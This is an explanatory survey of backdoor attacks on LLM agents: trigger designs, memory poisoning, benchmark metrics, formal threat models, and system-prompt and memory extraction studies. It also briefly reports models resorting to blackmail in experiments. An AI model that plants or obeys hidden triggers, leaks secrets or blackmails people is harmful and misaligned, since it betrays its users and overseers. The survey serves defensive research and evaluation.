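# Backdoor attacks on LLM agent workflows and the benchmarks that measure them

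## What an agent workflow is and what a backdoor in it does

A backdoor in an AI system is a hidden conditional behaviour. The system works normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular word, topic, date or situation, and then it does what an attacker chose in advance. Researchers first studied backdoors in programs that label images, then in programs that classify or write text, and since 2024 in agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the subject, says that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but cautions that this does not guarantee safety.

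### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for running shoes under €90. The agent's underlying language model, called its backbone, can do little with this request on its own. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model takes text in and puts text out, has no memory between calls, and stops after one answer. It can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to run the tool.

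That other software is the harness. It builds the model's context (the text the model reads at each step), runs its tool calls and holds its permissions. In the shoe example, the harness combines standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's message. It also searches the agent's long-term memory, which persists between sessions, and copies in whatever looks relevant, such as a shoe size, a dislike of leather or a delivery address. This lookup is called retrieval, and many agents also use it on collections of documents.

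The model now writes a short plan and a request to search the shop. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model reads them, opens two product pages, compares the shoes and requests a purchase, which the harness makes with the customer's stored card. Finally, the model writes a reply saying that the shoes will arrive on Thursday. The repeated cycle of planning, memory lookup and tool use is the agent workflow. The full record of one task, with every plan, lookup, call and result, is its trajectory.

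Along the way, the agent might have loaded a skill, perhaps one for converting shoe sizes between brands. A skill is an installable package that teaches an agent a task. In the Agent Skills format, it is a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the format an open standard in December 2025, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Installing a skill can put a stranger's instructions into the agent's context.

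(The vocabulary is not settled. Some developers reserve "harness" for the loop that calls the model and say "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions; others call everything except the model the harness. The broad sense suits questions of security, since an attacker can go after any of it.)

### From road signs to agents

The idea of a neural-network backdoor goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which was concerned with the risks of outsourced training. Training a network was expensive, so many users paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished model. A careful user would then test the model on held-out images and accept it if it was accurate enough. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoored model passes this test. They added altered images with false labels to the training data, and the network learned the false association along with its intended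 task. Their street-sign detector classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, yet lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. Some of the damage survived when the model was reused. After retraining on Swedish signs, a backdoored US model did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the image.

Much the same method works on text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, altered 1% of the training data for a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The program then put about 95% of the test reviews containing their trigger sentence in the category they had chosen, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within 2% of a clean model's. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes an attack on general-purpose language models in which the backdoor appears only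 after someone else fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further for their own task.

Work on language-model agents followed in 2024. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) trained backdoors into agents that operate a computer, navigate websites and shop. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) did the same to agents that shop and agents that use online tools. Both papers tampered with the model. AgentPoison left the model unchanged and instead put malicious records in the agent's memory or knowledge base. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls it the first backdoor attack aimed at agents with retrieval.

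### What changes when the model can act

A backdoor can make an agent buy, send or delete something, whereas a backdoor in an image classifier produces a wrong label. Reese and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as shifting from the final output to the whole decision process, which offers many more places to interfere.

Yang and colleagues used a shopping agent to illustrate where a trigger can appear. If the trigger is in the customer's request, asking for a certain kind of product makes the agent search only one brand's goods. The trigger can also be in the search results. The customer's request then contains no trigger and the agent searches normally, but once the favoured brand appears, the agent buys it without weighing the alternatives.

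Their third design changes the agent's intermediate steps but not its final result. For example, an agent with a choice of translation tools always calls the one the attacker picked. The translation is correct, so the user has no reason to complain, but a single call lets whoever runs the tool read the text. An ordinary text model mostly just produces an answer, so a backdoor in it has to show up there, whereas a backdoor in an agent can act in any of the dozen steps that the user never reads.

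Backdoor attacks also differ in who sets off the trigger. Traditionally, the attacker does it by putting a sticker on a sign or a sentence in a review. With agents, the trigger can be a common request, so ordinary customers can activate the backdoor without knowing it. Yang and colleagues consider this a much wider social danger. The attacker may also leave the trigger on a web page and wait for an agent to visit, which Wang and colleagues call a "passive" attack.

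A backdoored agent is not necessarily dangerous, because the damage depends heavily on the harness, a point Matsuoka (2026) emphasizes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The same hidden rule might produce odd text in a chat window, fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox, and destroy files where the harness gives the model a command line. Data theft requires all of the following: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a way to send data out of the system, and somebody to receive it.

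### Where the hidden rule sits

An agent that starts buying from the wrong seller may have a corrupted model or a corrupted memory, or it may be uncompromised but reading a malicious web page. The trajectories can look identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ, so it is useful to distinguish them.

A weight backdoor is stored in the model's trained parameters, or weights. Suppose a small shop downloads a free model that a stranger fine-tuned for online purchasing and also trained to prefer one brand whenever a customer wants sports shoes. Every copy of the model contains this preference, so the shop has to replace the model. Wiping the agent's memory or installing a new harness would leave the weights unchanged.

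In a contextual backdoor, the model is clean and the rule sits in something the harness loads again later: memory, retrieved documents, a skill or a settings file. For example, a customer might install a skill for finding presents whose instructions include a line that sends all December orders to one seller. The line has no effect until December. Deleting the skill removes the backdoor. Replacing the model may well not help, because the new model will read the same line. Matsuoka divides this class further into implants in memory or retrieved documents and implants in the harness's own skills and configuration, because the two require different clean-up.

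Prompt injection doesn't need a dormant rule. For example, a product page might contain text, invisible to human shoppers, that instructs any agent reading it to add an extended warranty. An agent that reads the page adds the warranty. The instruction disappears when the session ends unless something has stored it. If the agent saves a summary of the page to its memory, including the instruction, and retrieves that summary the next time the customer wants shoes, the injection has planted a contextual backdoor. Matsuoka's test for durability is whether the rule survives when someone clears the current context.

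The planted rule and the trigger are also separate. Different people can supply them, months apart, and the trigger may have no effect on an agent without the rule. The definition excludes two related problems. A malicious script inside a skill is ordinary malware if it runs without the model's involvement. An outsider who gets an untampered agent to reveal secrets by chatting with it has not exploited a backdoor, because nobody planted one.

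### Three numbers

Backdoor experiments report three basic measures, though their names vary. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials in which the agent does what the attacker specified. The false trigger rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the malicious behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of tasks the agent completes when no attack is present.

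In an invented example, a tester gives several shopping agents 100 tasks with a trigger and 100 ordinary tasks without one. The malicious act is buying from one particular seller, and an ordinary task counts as complete if the customer gets suitable shoes.

| Invented agent | Malicious act, 100 triggered tasks | Malicious act, 100 ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
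| Untampered | 5 | 4 | 88 |
| A | 90 | 4 | 87 |
| B | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| C | 90 | 4 | 41 |

Agents A, B and C all have an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, but only A has a backdoor that anyone would worry about. B buys from the same seller almost every time, with or without the trigger, so it is just biased, and its owner will probably notice within days. C behaves conditionally, but it fails more than half of its ordinary tasks and would not stay in service long. Without the column of triggered tasks, agent A is almost indistinguishable from the untampered one, and a buyer who tests an agent only on normal work sees only those remaining results. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a benchmark for agent workflows, reports the same conclusion from its own trials: "strong clean performance does not imply robustness."

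The untampered agent in the table bought from the suspect seller in 5 of the triggered tasks, so the backdoor should be credited with 85 points rather than 90. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed this subtraction in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, after finding that most of the ASR in text attacks triggered by a style or a sentence structure came from something other than the backdoor. The correction matters for agents too. When Yang and colleagues put their trigger in the search results, their most heavily poisoned agent had an ASR of 78%, which the correction reduces to 69 points because a clean agent scored 9%, presumably because the favoured brand is sometimes a sensible purchase.

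Small false trigger rates deserve more attention than they usually get. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and the trigger is present in 10 of them, an ASR of 90% means 9 intended activations. A false trigger rate of 4% means about 400 accidental ones, so the backdoor would mostly fire by mistake and draw complaints. At 0.2%, there would be about 20 accidental activations. Measuring rates this low takes many trials, because zero false triggers in 100 ordinary tasks is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3% at 95% confidence.

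Published attacks have succeeded on all three measures at once. Across three models, three kinds of task and two fine-tuning methods, Wang and colleagues got ASRs between 85% and 100% with the trigger and 0% without it. Their agents also took about as many correct steps on clean tasks as untampered ones. They had poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which is a large share. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested each set-up on 1,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary queries, enough to detect rare mistakes. ASR was above 94% throughout. One-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. Normal performance fell by less than 1%, but this was measured with MT-Bench, which grades conversation, not tool use.

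A backdoor in memory works only if the agent stores the poisoned note, later retrieves it and acts on it. A single ASR doesn't show which of these steps failed, so *MemPoison* (2026) reports separate rates for storage and retrieval, alongside ASR and accuracy on untriggered queries.

### Attacks scored on benchmark suites

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for scoring them, so researchers can compare agents or attacks on equal terms. "Backdoor attacks on benchmarks" mainly means attacks that researchers run and score on such suites. Yang and colleagues, for instance, tested their shopping backdoors on WebShop, a simulated store, with 200 ordinary instructions and 100 aimed at the trigger. The backdoors were in the agents they had trained, not in the store's scoring. Corrupting a benchmark so that it gives false scores is a different kind of attack.

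Scoring an agent properly requires checking more than its reply. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome to check is whether the reservation exists in the database. Even checking the outcome can miss a backdoor. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a grader who checked only the finished translations would have passed the backdoored agent. Finding the attack required going through the agent's trajectories and counting how often it called each tool.

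## Formal models of a backdoored workflow

Searching a trajectory for signs of a backdoor requires knowing which steps the backdoor can alter. The shoe example is too imprecise to establish this, so researchers have modeled the workflow mathematically. The published models differ mainly in how much of the agent they include. The earliest covers the language model and a single task, and later ones add memory, tools and the harness with its permissions.

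### A backdoor trained into the steps

Yang and colleagues start from ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes a short thought before each action. The customer's request is q. At step i, the model produces a thought and an action, which the paper treats as a single item, taᵢ, and the environment returns an observation, oᵢ, such as a page of search results. The model draws each taᵢ from a probability distribution π, which depends on its weights, the request and everything that has happened so far in the task:

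taᵢ ~ π(taᵢ | q, ta₁ … taᵢ₋₁, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

To plant a backdoor, the attacker writes poisoned trajectories and trains the agent's weights to maximize their probability, mixing in normal trajectories to keep the agent useful. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it has twelve factors for an agent that takes twelve steps but only one, the answer, for an ordinary text model.

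The environment supplies the observations, so the attacker doesn't train the agent to produce them. The attack can still change them by changing the agent's actions. For example, if the agent searches for a different brand, it gets different results.

The notation also shows when the misbehaviour can start. If the trigger is in the request, the misbehaviour can start with the agent's first thought, as in the shopping agent that searches only one brand's goods, or it can start later. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to delete one file, and the agent finds the right directory normally, then deletes everything in it. If the trigger is in an observation, at least one normal step has to come first, because the agent must act before the environment returns anything.

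The trigger can be in the request or in an observation, and the attack can change the final result or only an intermediate step, which makes four combinations. The paper names three attacks. Query-Attack and Observation-Attack both change the final result, with the trigger in the request for the first and in an observation for the second. Thought-Attack changes only the intermediate steps, as in the translation agent that always calls the tool the attacker picked. The trigger in that experiment was in the request.

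The mathematics also allows a trigger that the agent encounters during a task to change its intermediate steps without changing the result. For instance, a shopping agent that sees a price in dollars on a product page could always use one particular conversion tool, which returns the right amount in euros but also records what the customer is looking at. Neither the request nor the purchase would look odd. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which uses nearly the same notation, shows that the trigger can be the presence of a certain file in a directory rather than text that somebody wrote.

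In this formulation, the attacker changes only the model's weights, and the agent keeps no memory between tasks. The formulation therefore can't describe an agent with a clean model and a poisoned note in its memory.

### One altered note, four steps

*BackdoorAgent* splits the agent into functions that run at each step t: P makes a plan, M looks something up in memory, and T runs a tool. They all read the request q, the context xₜ and an internal state sₜ, which holds records that the model may not see directly, such as an index of the memory store. The memory lookup can also use the plan, and the tool call can use both the plan and the memory result:

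pₜ = P(q, xₜ, sₜ), mₜ = M(q, xₜ, sₜ, pₜ), oₜ = T(q, xₜ, sₜ, pₜ, mₜ)

The harness then writes the results back into the context for the next step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∪ {pₜ, mₜ, oₜ}

The new context is the old one plus the latest plan, memory result and tool result. A separate rule updates the internal state from the same items. Anything an attacker inserts into one of these items is therefore available to every function from the next step on.

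Suppose an attacker has altered one note in the customer's memory but left the model and the tools clean. The note now records a wish to buy running shoes only from a certain seller, and any request for running shoes is the trigger.

1. The agent plans to check the customer's preferences and then search. The lookup returns a shoe size, the dislike of leather and the altered note. Since the tool call can use the memory result, the agent searches only that seller's stock. The harness adds the plan, the note and the search results to the context.
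2. The agent now reads a context in which the seller appears both in a note and in a list of results. It plans to compare two of the seller's shoes. The memory lookup can come back empty at this step without making any difference. Two product pages join the context.
3. The agent picks the cheaper pair, at €88, and the harness buys it. A better pair was on sale elsewhere for €70, but no page in the context mentions it.
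4. The agent tells the customer when the shoes will arrive and saves a summary of the purchase, including the seller's name. The summary is accurate. The next time the customer wants running shoes, the lookup may return it alongside the altered note, as apparent confirmation.

Even if the agent's owner had found and deleted the note between steps 1 and 2, the purchase would probably have gone ahead, because the context already contained a copy of the note and results selected using it.

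*BackdoorAgent* represents an attack by replacing P, M or T with a tampered version and leaving the other two alone. In the example only M is abnormal, and the rest of the damage follows from the update rule. (In the paper's own trials, memory attacks had the highest average success rate in four of five model families.)

The rule is an idealization because it only adds items to the context. Real context windows are limited, and a harness on a long task may drop or summarize old material. A model may also read an altered note and ignore it, so the equations describe which later steps an item can reach but not which ones it will change.

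The division into planning, memory and tools also doesn't show where the attacker's change is stored. The paper's planning group includes both BadAgent, which alters the model's weights, and BadChain, which needs no access to the model's internals. That grouping makes sense for studying how an effect spreads, but it doesn't help an owner decide whether to discard the model.

### The whole system as a conditional policy

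Matsuoka describes the deployed system with a single rule for choosing an action a:

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here x is the current conversation, e is the environment (retrieved documents, web pages, tool descriptions), m is persistent memory or configuration, and h is the state of the harness, including its permissions. T, which earlier stood for tools, is now a test that returns 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The attacker wants a high ASR when T is 1, and high clean accuracy and a low false trigger rate when T is 0.

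The test can combine all four inputs, so a backdoor might activate only when the customer wants shoes, a sale is on, the stored address is in a certain city, and the agent is allowed to pay without asking. Someone who tests the same model in a chat window will never see the malicious branch, because the model has no permission to pay there. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat interface cannot certify its behaviour inside a different harness.

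In the same notation, a weight backdoor puts the rule in the model's parameters, while a contextual backdoor supplies it through e, m or h.

The equation is so general that almost any conditional behaviour fits it. An agent that recommends waterproof shoes when the forecast is bad also has two branches and a test. A branch is a backdoor only if someone planted it, which the equation does not represent. Matsuoka therefore treats harmful conditional behaviour that nobody planted as a separate category. In experiments by Anthropic, for example, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when the scenario left no other apparent way to reach their goal. An investigator of such a case has no tampered file to find or secret trigger to reconstruct, but tight permissions limit the damage whether or not the behaviour was planted.

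### When a backdoor can leak data

Matsuoka's condition for a data leak is

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

where ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for the secret, the trigger, the authority to act, the exit and the receiver. If any of them is missing, there is no leak.

Suppose one model has a weight backdoor that makes it try to send a customer's home address to a stranger whenever the customer asks for help with a present. The customer makes this request in each of these settings.

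| | Chat window on the customer's own computer, no tools | Sandbox with files, no network | Networked agent with credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only if the customer types the address | If the address is in the files | Yes, in memory |
| Trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority | No, it can only write text | Yes, inside the sandbox | Yes |
| Way out | Only if the customer passes the text on | No | Yes, by web request or email |
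| Receiver | None connected | None connected | The stranger |
| Outcome | Perhaps an odd reply | A failed attempt | A leak |

The first column applies only if the chat runs locally. A company that hosts the chat receives whatever the customer types and can keep it without a backdoor. The reply can also carry a secret. Matsuoka cites TrojanStego, an experiment in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking prose and transmitted them with 87% accuracy on new prompts. A customer who posted such a reply in public would leak the secret.

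The sandbox is safe only while it stays closed. If someone later connects it to the internet so the agent can check prices, the existing backdoor will start to work without any change to the model.

For the networked agent, the defender has to choose which condition to remove. The trigger is a poor choice because only the attacker knows it, and the receiver is usually beyond the defender's control. The harness controls access, authority and exits, and the defender can restrict them without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Matsuoka recommends that no single run of an agent have unrestricted access to both secrets and the outside world. In the shop example, one agent could read the customer's memory with no network connection, and another could place the order knowing only the product number. Finding every exit is difficult. Besides obvious exits such as emails and web requests, data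 can leave through a search query or through an image address that the model writes and the software fetches automatically.

Blocking the ways data can leave a sandbox prevents leaks but not other kinds of harm, since the agent can still delete the files it was given. Matsuoka lists different requirements for large-scale destruction: a hidden rule must exist, survive until someone needs it, and meet its trigger; the agent must have authority and be able to reach something valuable; and containment and recovery must fail. An offline backup removes the last requirement by making deleted files recoverable, though it doesn't prevent the initial deletion.

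To hit many agents at once, an attacker also needs a way to reach them. The attacker can distribute a tampered model or skill, or poison shared memory after release, and later broadcast the trigger. Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack to each other. Matsuoka derives the smallest sets of defences that close all these routes. If none of the basic requirements can be removed, the defender must either block both trigger broadcasts and agent-to-agent spread, or secure releases, writes to shared memory and agent-to-agent spread together. Scanning every new model, however thoroughly, helps only to secure releases, which is one of the three defences in the second set.

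These conditions are all either true or false, with no probabilities attached. A 94% attack success rate on one harness can't be used to estimate the rate on another, much less how many agents in use contain a backdoor. Matsuoka makes it an explicit rule that laboratory evidence for each link shows that the chain is feasible, but not that anyone has completed it. A review of public incidents up to August 2026 found no case of the full destructive chain.

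### Is prompt injection a backdoor?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that backdoor attacks on agents are "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks", meaning attacks through material that the agent reads. This makes some sense, because the attack they have in mind looks like a backdoor to the user. An innocent user asks an ordinary question, the agent retrieves a poisoned document and does what the attacker wants, and the user gets the expected reply. But they place under the same heading the query, observation and thought attacks that Yang and colleagues trained into a model's weights, so the term covers both a corrupted model and an unmodified one that has read a poisoned document.

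*BackdoorAgent*'s definition is nearly as broad. It requires benign behaviour on the clean workflow and malicious behaviour when a trigger enters the plan, the memory result or the tool result. The product page with the hidden instruction to add a warranty meets this definition because the agent adds the warranty only after reading that text, which is both the trigger and the rule.

Matsuoka's stricter definition requires an implant to be both latent and durable. An implant is latent if it changes how the system will behave in future but stays inactive under ordinary conditions, and durable if clearing the current context doesn't remove it. Only the first two of the five cases below meet this definition, though all five are backdoors in the broad usage.

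| Case | Latent | Durable | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to prefer one brand of sports shoes | Yes | Yes | Replace the model |
| Memory note that applies only to running shoes | Yes | Yes | Rebuild the memory |
| Web page that makes the agent add a warranty at once | No | No | Clear the context and block the page |
| Web page that makes it add one if the basket passes €200 | Yes, within the session | No | Clear the context and block the page |
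| Stored instruction to forward every invoice | No, if invoices are routine | Yes | Rebuild the memory |

The invoice case comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). An email presents forwarding invoices as the user's own preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the preference might leak all the later ones. Whether the stored instruction is latent depends on how often the firm sends invoices. If it sends them daily, the agent misbehaves daily, but if it sends them once a year, the instruction lies dormant for months. Latency affects how long the problem goes unnoticed, but the repair is the same in both cases because durability determines what the owner has to clean.

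An injection can change class, and *MemoryDojo*'s formal model shows when. The attacker adds text to one tool result in one session and then does nothing more. When session t ends, the memory software updates the store:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, session t)

Before the next session, the harness searches the updated store and puts what it finds into the new context. Any later misbehaviour caused by the attacker's text must therefore have come through memory. If the owner discards the session before the update, the attack ends. After the update, whether the attack survives depends on what U did with the text. Some memory software extracts facts, some rewrites and links notes, and any of these operations may keep, distort or lose the attacker's text. The same web page can be a temporary injection for one agent and a contextual backdoor for another with the same model. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) calls the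 lasting version "sleeper memory poisoning".

Once the text is in memory, deleting the original entry may not be enough. *MemoryDojo* distinguishes persistence, in which the harness keeps retrieving the original entry, from propagation, in which later sessions write the attacker's content into new entries or previously harmless ones. Matsuoka therefore advises first revoking the agent's credentials and closing its network exits, which helps even before anyone has found the rule, and then rebuilding the memory from records of known origin. Restoring a backup of the whole store could bring the rule back. If several agents share a memory, the owner has to clean each agent before reconnecting it, because one missed copy can return the rule to all the others.

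## How a backdoor differs from extraction through conversation alone

Cleaning an agent's memory doesn't stop an attacker who extracts information through conversation alone, because that attacker planted nothing there. Suppose the shoe shop's harness begins every conversation with a system prompt, a page of standing instructions that lists the agent's tools, the refund rules and the largest discount the agent may offer a hesitant customer. The shop considers the discount limit confidential. A customer who wants to know it chats with the agent for ten minutes and learns the limit and most of the refund rules. The customer used the same chat window as everyone else, and no one has tampered with the model, the memory or the tools.

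This is interaction-only extraction, recovering hidden information from a deployed system by exchanging ordinary messages with it. It works because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's messages as one stream of text. Training makes the model tend to prioritize the shop's instructions, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

| | Backdoor | Extraction through conversation |
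|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to alter training data, weights, memory, documents or a component such as a skill | An ordinary user's access |
| When the attack takes place | The attacker plants a rule, and the trigger appears later, perhaps by months | During the conversation |
| What the attacker alters | The model, or something the harness loads again | Nothing |
| What the victim loses | Correct behaviour, and sometimes secrets as a result | Secrecy |
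| How long it lasts | Until someone replaces the model or removes the stored rule | The conversation ends, but the attacker keeps the information |
| How researchers judge success | Attack success rate, false trigger rate and clean accuracy | Likeness to the true prompt, an exact match with a planted secret, or agreement between repeated answers |
| What repairs it | A clean model or clean stored material | New passwords and keys for any that leaked, and a prompt with no secrets in it |

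The victims usually differ too. In extraction, the person chatting is the attacker and the shop loses something, whereas with a backdoor the person chatting is often the victim.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm. The harm can come within one model call, within one session, or in a later session through memory. A rule in the weights can stay dormant indefinitely, whereas conversational extraction is over within a session, so a defender has to catch it as it happens. Chu also argues that a defence that inspects only one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part, which follows almost directly from the definitions. For example, a filter that checks replies for text from the system prompt might stop the curious customer, but it would be useless against a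 model that buys from the wrong seller.

### "100% success" on 41 models

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of extraction. Its system, JustAsk, is an AI coding agent that questions other models about their hidden instructions. The researchers wrote its 28 conversational strategies in advance. For each target, JustAsk learns which to use, favouring those that have worked so far and those it has hardly tried. It sees only the target's replies and can make up to 20 attempts per model.

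JustAsk targeted the January 2026 versions of 41 commercial models: 12 closed models, 23 with downloadable weights and 6 community fine-tunes. It reached them through OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models through one interface. Zheng and colleagues report successful extraction from all 41. Extraction took an average of 4.8 conversational turns for closed models and 1.3 for fine-tunes, and a single request was enough for 33 of the 41 models.

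For most of these models, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with the answers, so they measured how well the answers agreed with each other. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as the maximum. Self-consistency compares answers obtained with the same strategy, and cross-consistency compares answers obtained with different ones:

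consistency score = (self-consistency + cross-consistency) / 2

An extraction counts as a success if the score is at least 0.7. Zheng and colleagues picked this threshold after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts, and the main result depends heavily on it.

| Consistency score required | Models counted as successes |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 46.3% |

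Their own grading of the recovered texts is more informative. Across 41 models, they classed one text (2%) as verbatim, 12 (29%) as strong paraphrases with specific rules and priorities, and 28 (68%) as weak paraphrases containing little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. The verbatim text came from Grok 4.1 Fast, which reveals its instructions without resistance and whose developer, xAI, has published them anyway.

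### What agreement between answers can prove

A model may give much the same account of its instructions every time because of a hidden prompt or because of its training. In a worked example from the paper, two answers both describe an assistant that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, which comfortably counts as a success. But almost any commercial chatbot could give that description with no system prompt, because developers train models to behave that way and to say so. One way to find out how much this matters would be to run JustAsk on models with an empty system prompt and count how many pass.

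In the JustAsk tests, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer. StepFun's model Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the question was worded. It still passed with a score of 0.770, the average of its self-consistency (0.851) and cross-consistency (0.689). Zheng and colleagues plausibly attribute the confusion to training on other models' outputs. If so, at least part of what JustAsk "extracted" came from the training data.

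The checks against known prompts are much better evidence, since a model can't easily guess specific details. The recovered Grok prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the published one and included specific product names. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers compared one recovered prompt with text that others had obtained by reverse-engineering the software. The similarity was 0.94, and both versions contained the same restrictions on changing files. JustAsk also recovered the prompts of two open-source coding tools, Gemini CLI (0.872 similarity) and Codex CLI (0.671).

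In a further test, the researchers gave four models a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and allowed three attempts to extract it. JustAsk scored between 0.727 and 0.812. Raccoon, an older method that replays a fixed list of requests, scored about 0.95 on two of the models but only 0.701 on the most resistant one.

Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt as conversations progressed. Consistency is therefore a good guide to accuracy when there is a prompt to recover. The correlation doesn't help when the model has no prompt, or when the prompt contains much less than the model outputs.

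Similarity to the true prompt has problems of its own. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, took an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize coming events, and reversed it so that the agent refuses to do any of this. On a common measure of word overlap, the reversed version scored 84% and a correct restatement in different words scored 27%. Measures of sentence meaning do better, but they can still mislead. One older extraction method scored 74% on such a measure against an agent that operates a phone, while recovering none of the structural keywords in its prompt, such as its role, operations and constraints. (Scores from different embedding models aren't interchangeable, so this isn't the same as 0.74 on JustAsk's scale.)

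Planting a random code in the system prompt avoids the problem, because a model can't produce the code by paraphrasing. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told each one never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code. Counting only exact matches, the agent extracted it from 296 models (82%). Of the other 67, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so they can't be counted as safe.

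A match shows that the model prioritized a user's request over its system prompt at least once. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the model would do this consistently or reveal information it identified as sensitive. But a match does show that text that existed only in the hidden prompt reached the user, which 41 consistency scores can't show.

### Telling the model to keep quiet

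Zheng and colleagues tested two defences on four models with known prompts. One was a plain request not to share the configuration. The other was a much longer text that listed the known extraction strategies and gave the model a sentence to refuse with.

| Defence | Average similarity to the true prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | |
| Plain instruction | 0.676 | 6.0% |
| Attack-aware instruction | 0.587 | 18.4% |

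With the plain instruction, similarity for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. Even with the attack-aware instruction, similarity stayed above 0.5 for all four models, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can still learn a substantial amount.

That conclusion is hard to evaluate because the "known" prompts were built from JustAsk's earlier extractions. They contained a model name, a developer, principles such as helpfulness and safety, and a list of things to refuse. A model's description of its own training would resemble such a prompt even if the model disclosed nothing, so 0.587 may be closer to zero leakage than it looks. An earlier version of the test used planted secrets such as access keys, which would have shown whether the prompts had leaked, but the researchers dropped them, partly because they were impractical to extract.

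How effective a defence appears can depend on the measure used. When Li and colleagues added a plain instruction not to disclose the prompt, the similarity achieved by their own attack fell only from 81% to 73%, but the share of structural keywords it recovered, which reflects how much of the important content leaked, fell from 50% to 15%.

Models also differ widely in how well they resist extraction. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) counted an extraction as successful only if its similarity to the true prompt was at least 0.9. Without a defence, their success rates on GPT-4.1 ranged from 29% to 80%, depending on the prompts and the attack. Adding a plain instruction as a defence reduced the rates to zero on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4, but they remained between 65% and 75% on the smaller Gemma-2.

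These results seem to conflict with the finding that 296 models revealed a code despite an explicit and detailed prohibition. The most likely explanation is the attacker's persistence. Das and colleagues used fixed requests, and Li and colleagues had not designed their attack to get round a defence, whereas Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used an agent and a human who could change approach after each refusal. A secret may also be easier to extract from a prompt that contains little else than from a long one.

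It is safest to assume that a determined user can read the system prompt. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for developers, advises them not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. The shoe shop could have its checkout software reject any discount above the limit, whatever the agent has promised. A customer who learned the limit could then bargain harder but couldn't get a larger discount than it allows.

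### Extraction that leaves something behind

Attackers can also extract data from an agent's memory. If all the shop's customers share one memory store, one customer's questions may make the agent retrieve and repeat other people's records. Many systems prevent this by tying each record to one user's account. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this separation that depends on the agent's tools.

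An agent often copies details from memory into its tool calls. For example, it might send a customer's shoe size to an outside service that checks the fit. In the SPORE attack, the attacker runs such a service, and its replies contain instructions that make the agent look up more of what it has stored about the customer and send that too. The attacker needs more than an ordinary user's access, because they have to get a malicious tool into the victim's agent. Separating customers' accounts doesn't prevent the attack, because it involves only the victim's account.

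Gao and colleagues tested three settings on an agent running GPT-5-mini with 200 medical conversations in its memory.

| How the victim uses the agent | What the attacker leaves behind | Records taken |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the malicious tool 200 times | Nothing | 80.0% |
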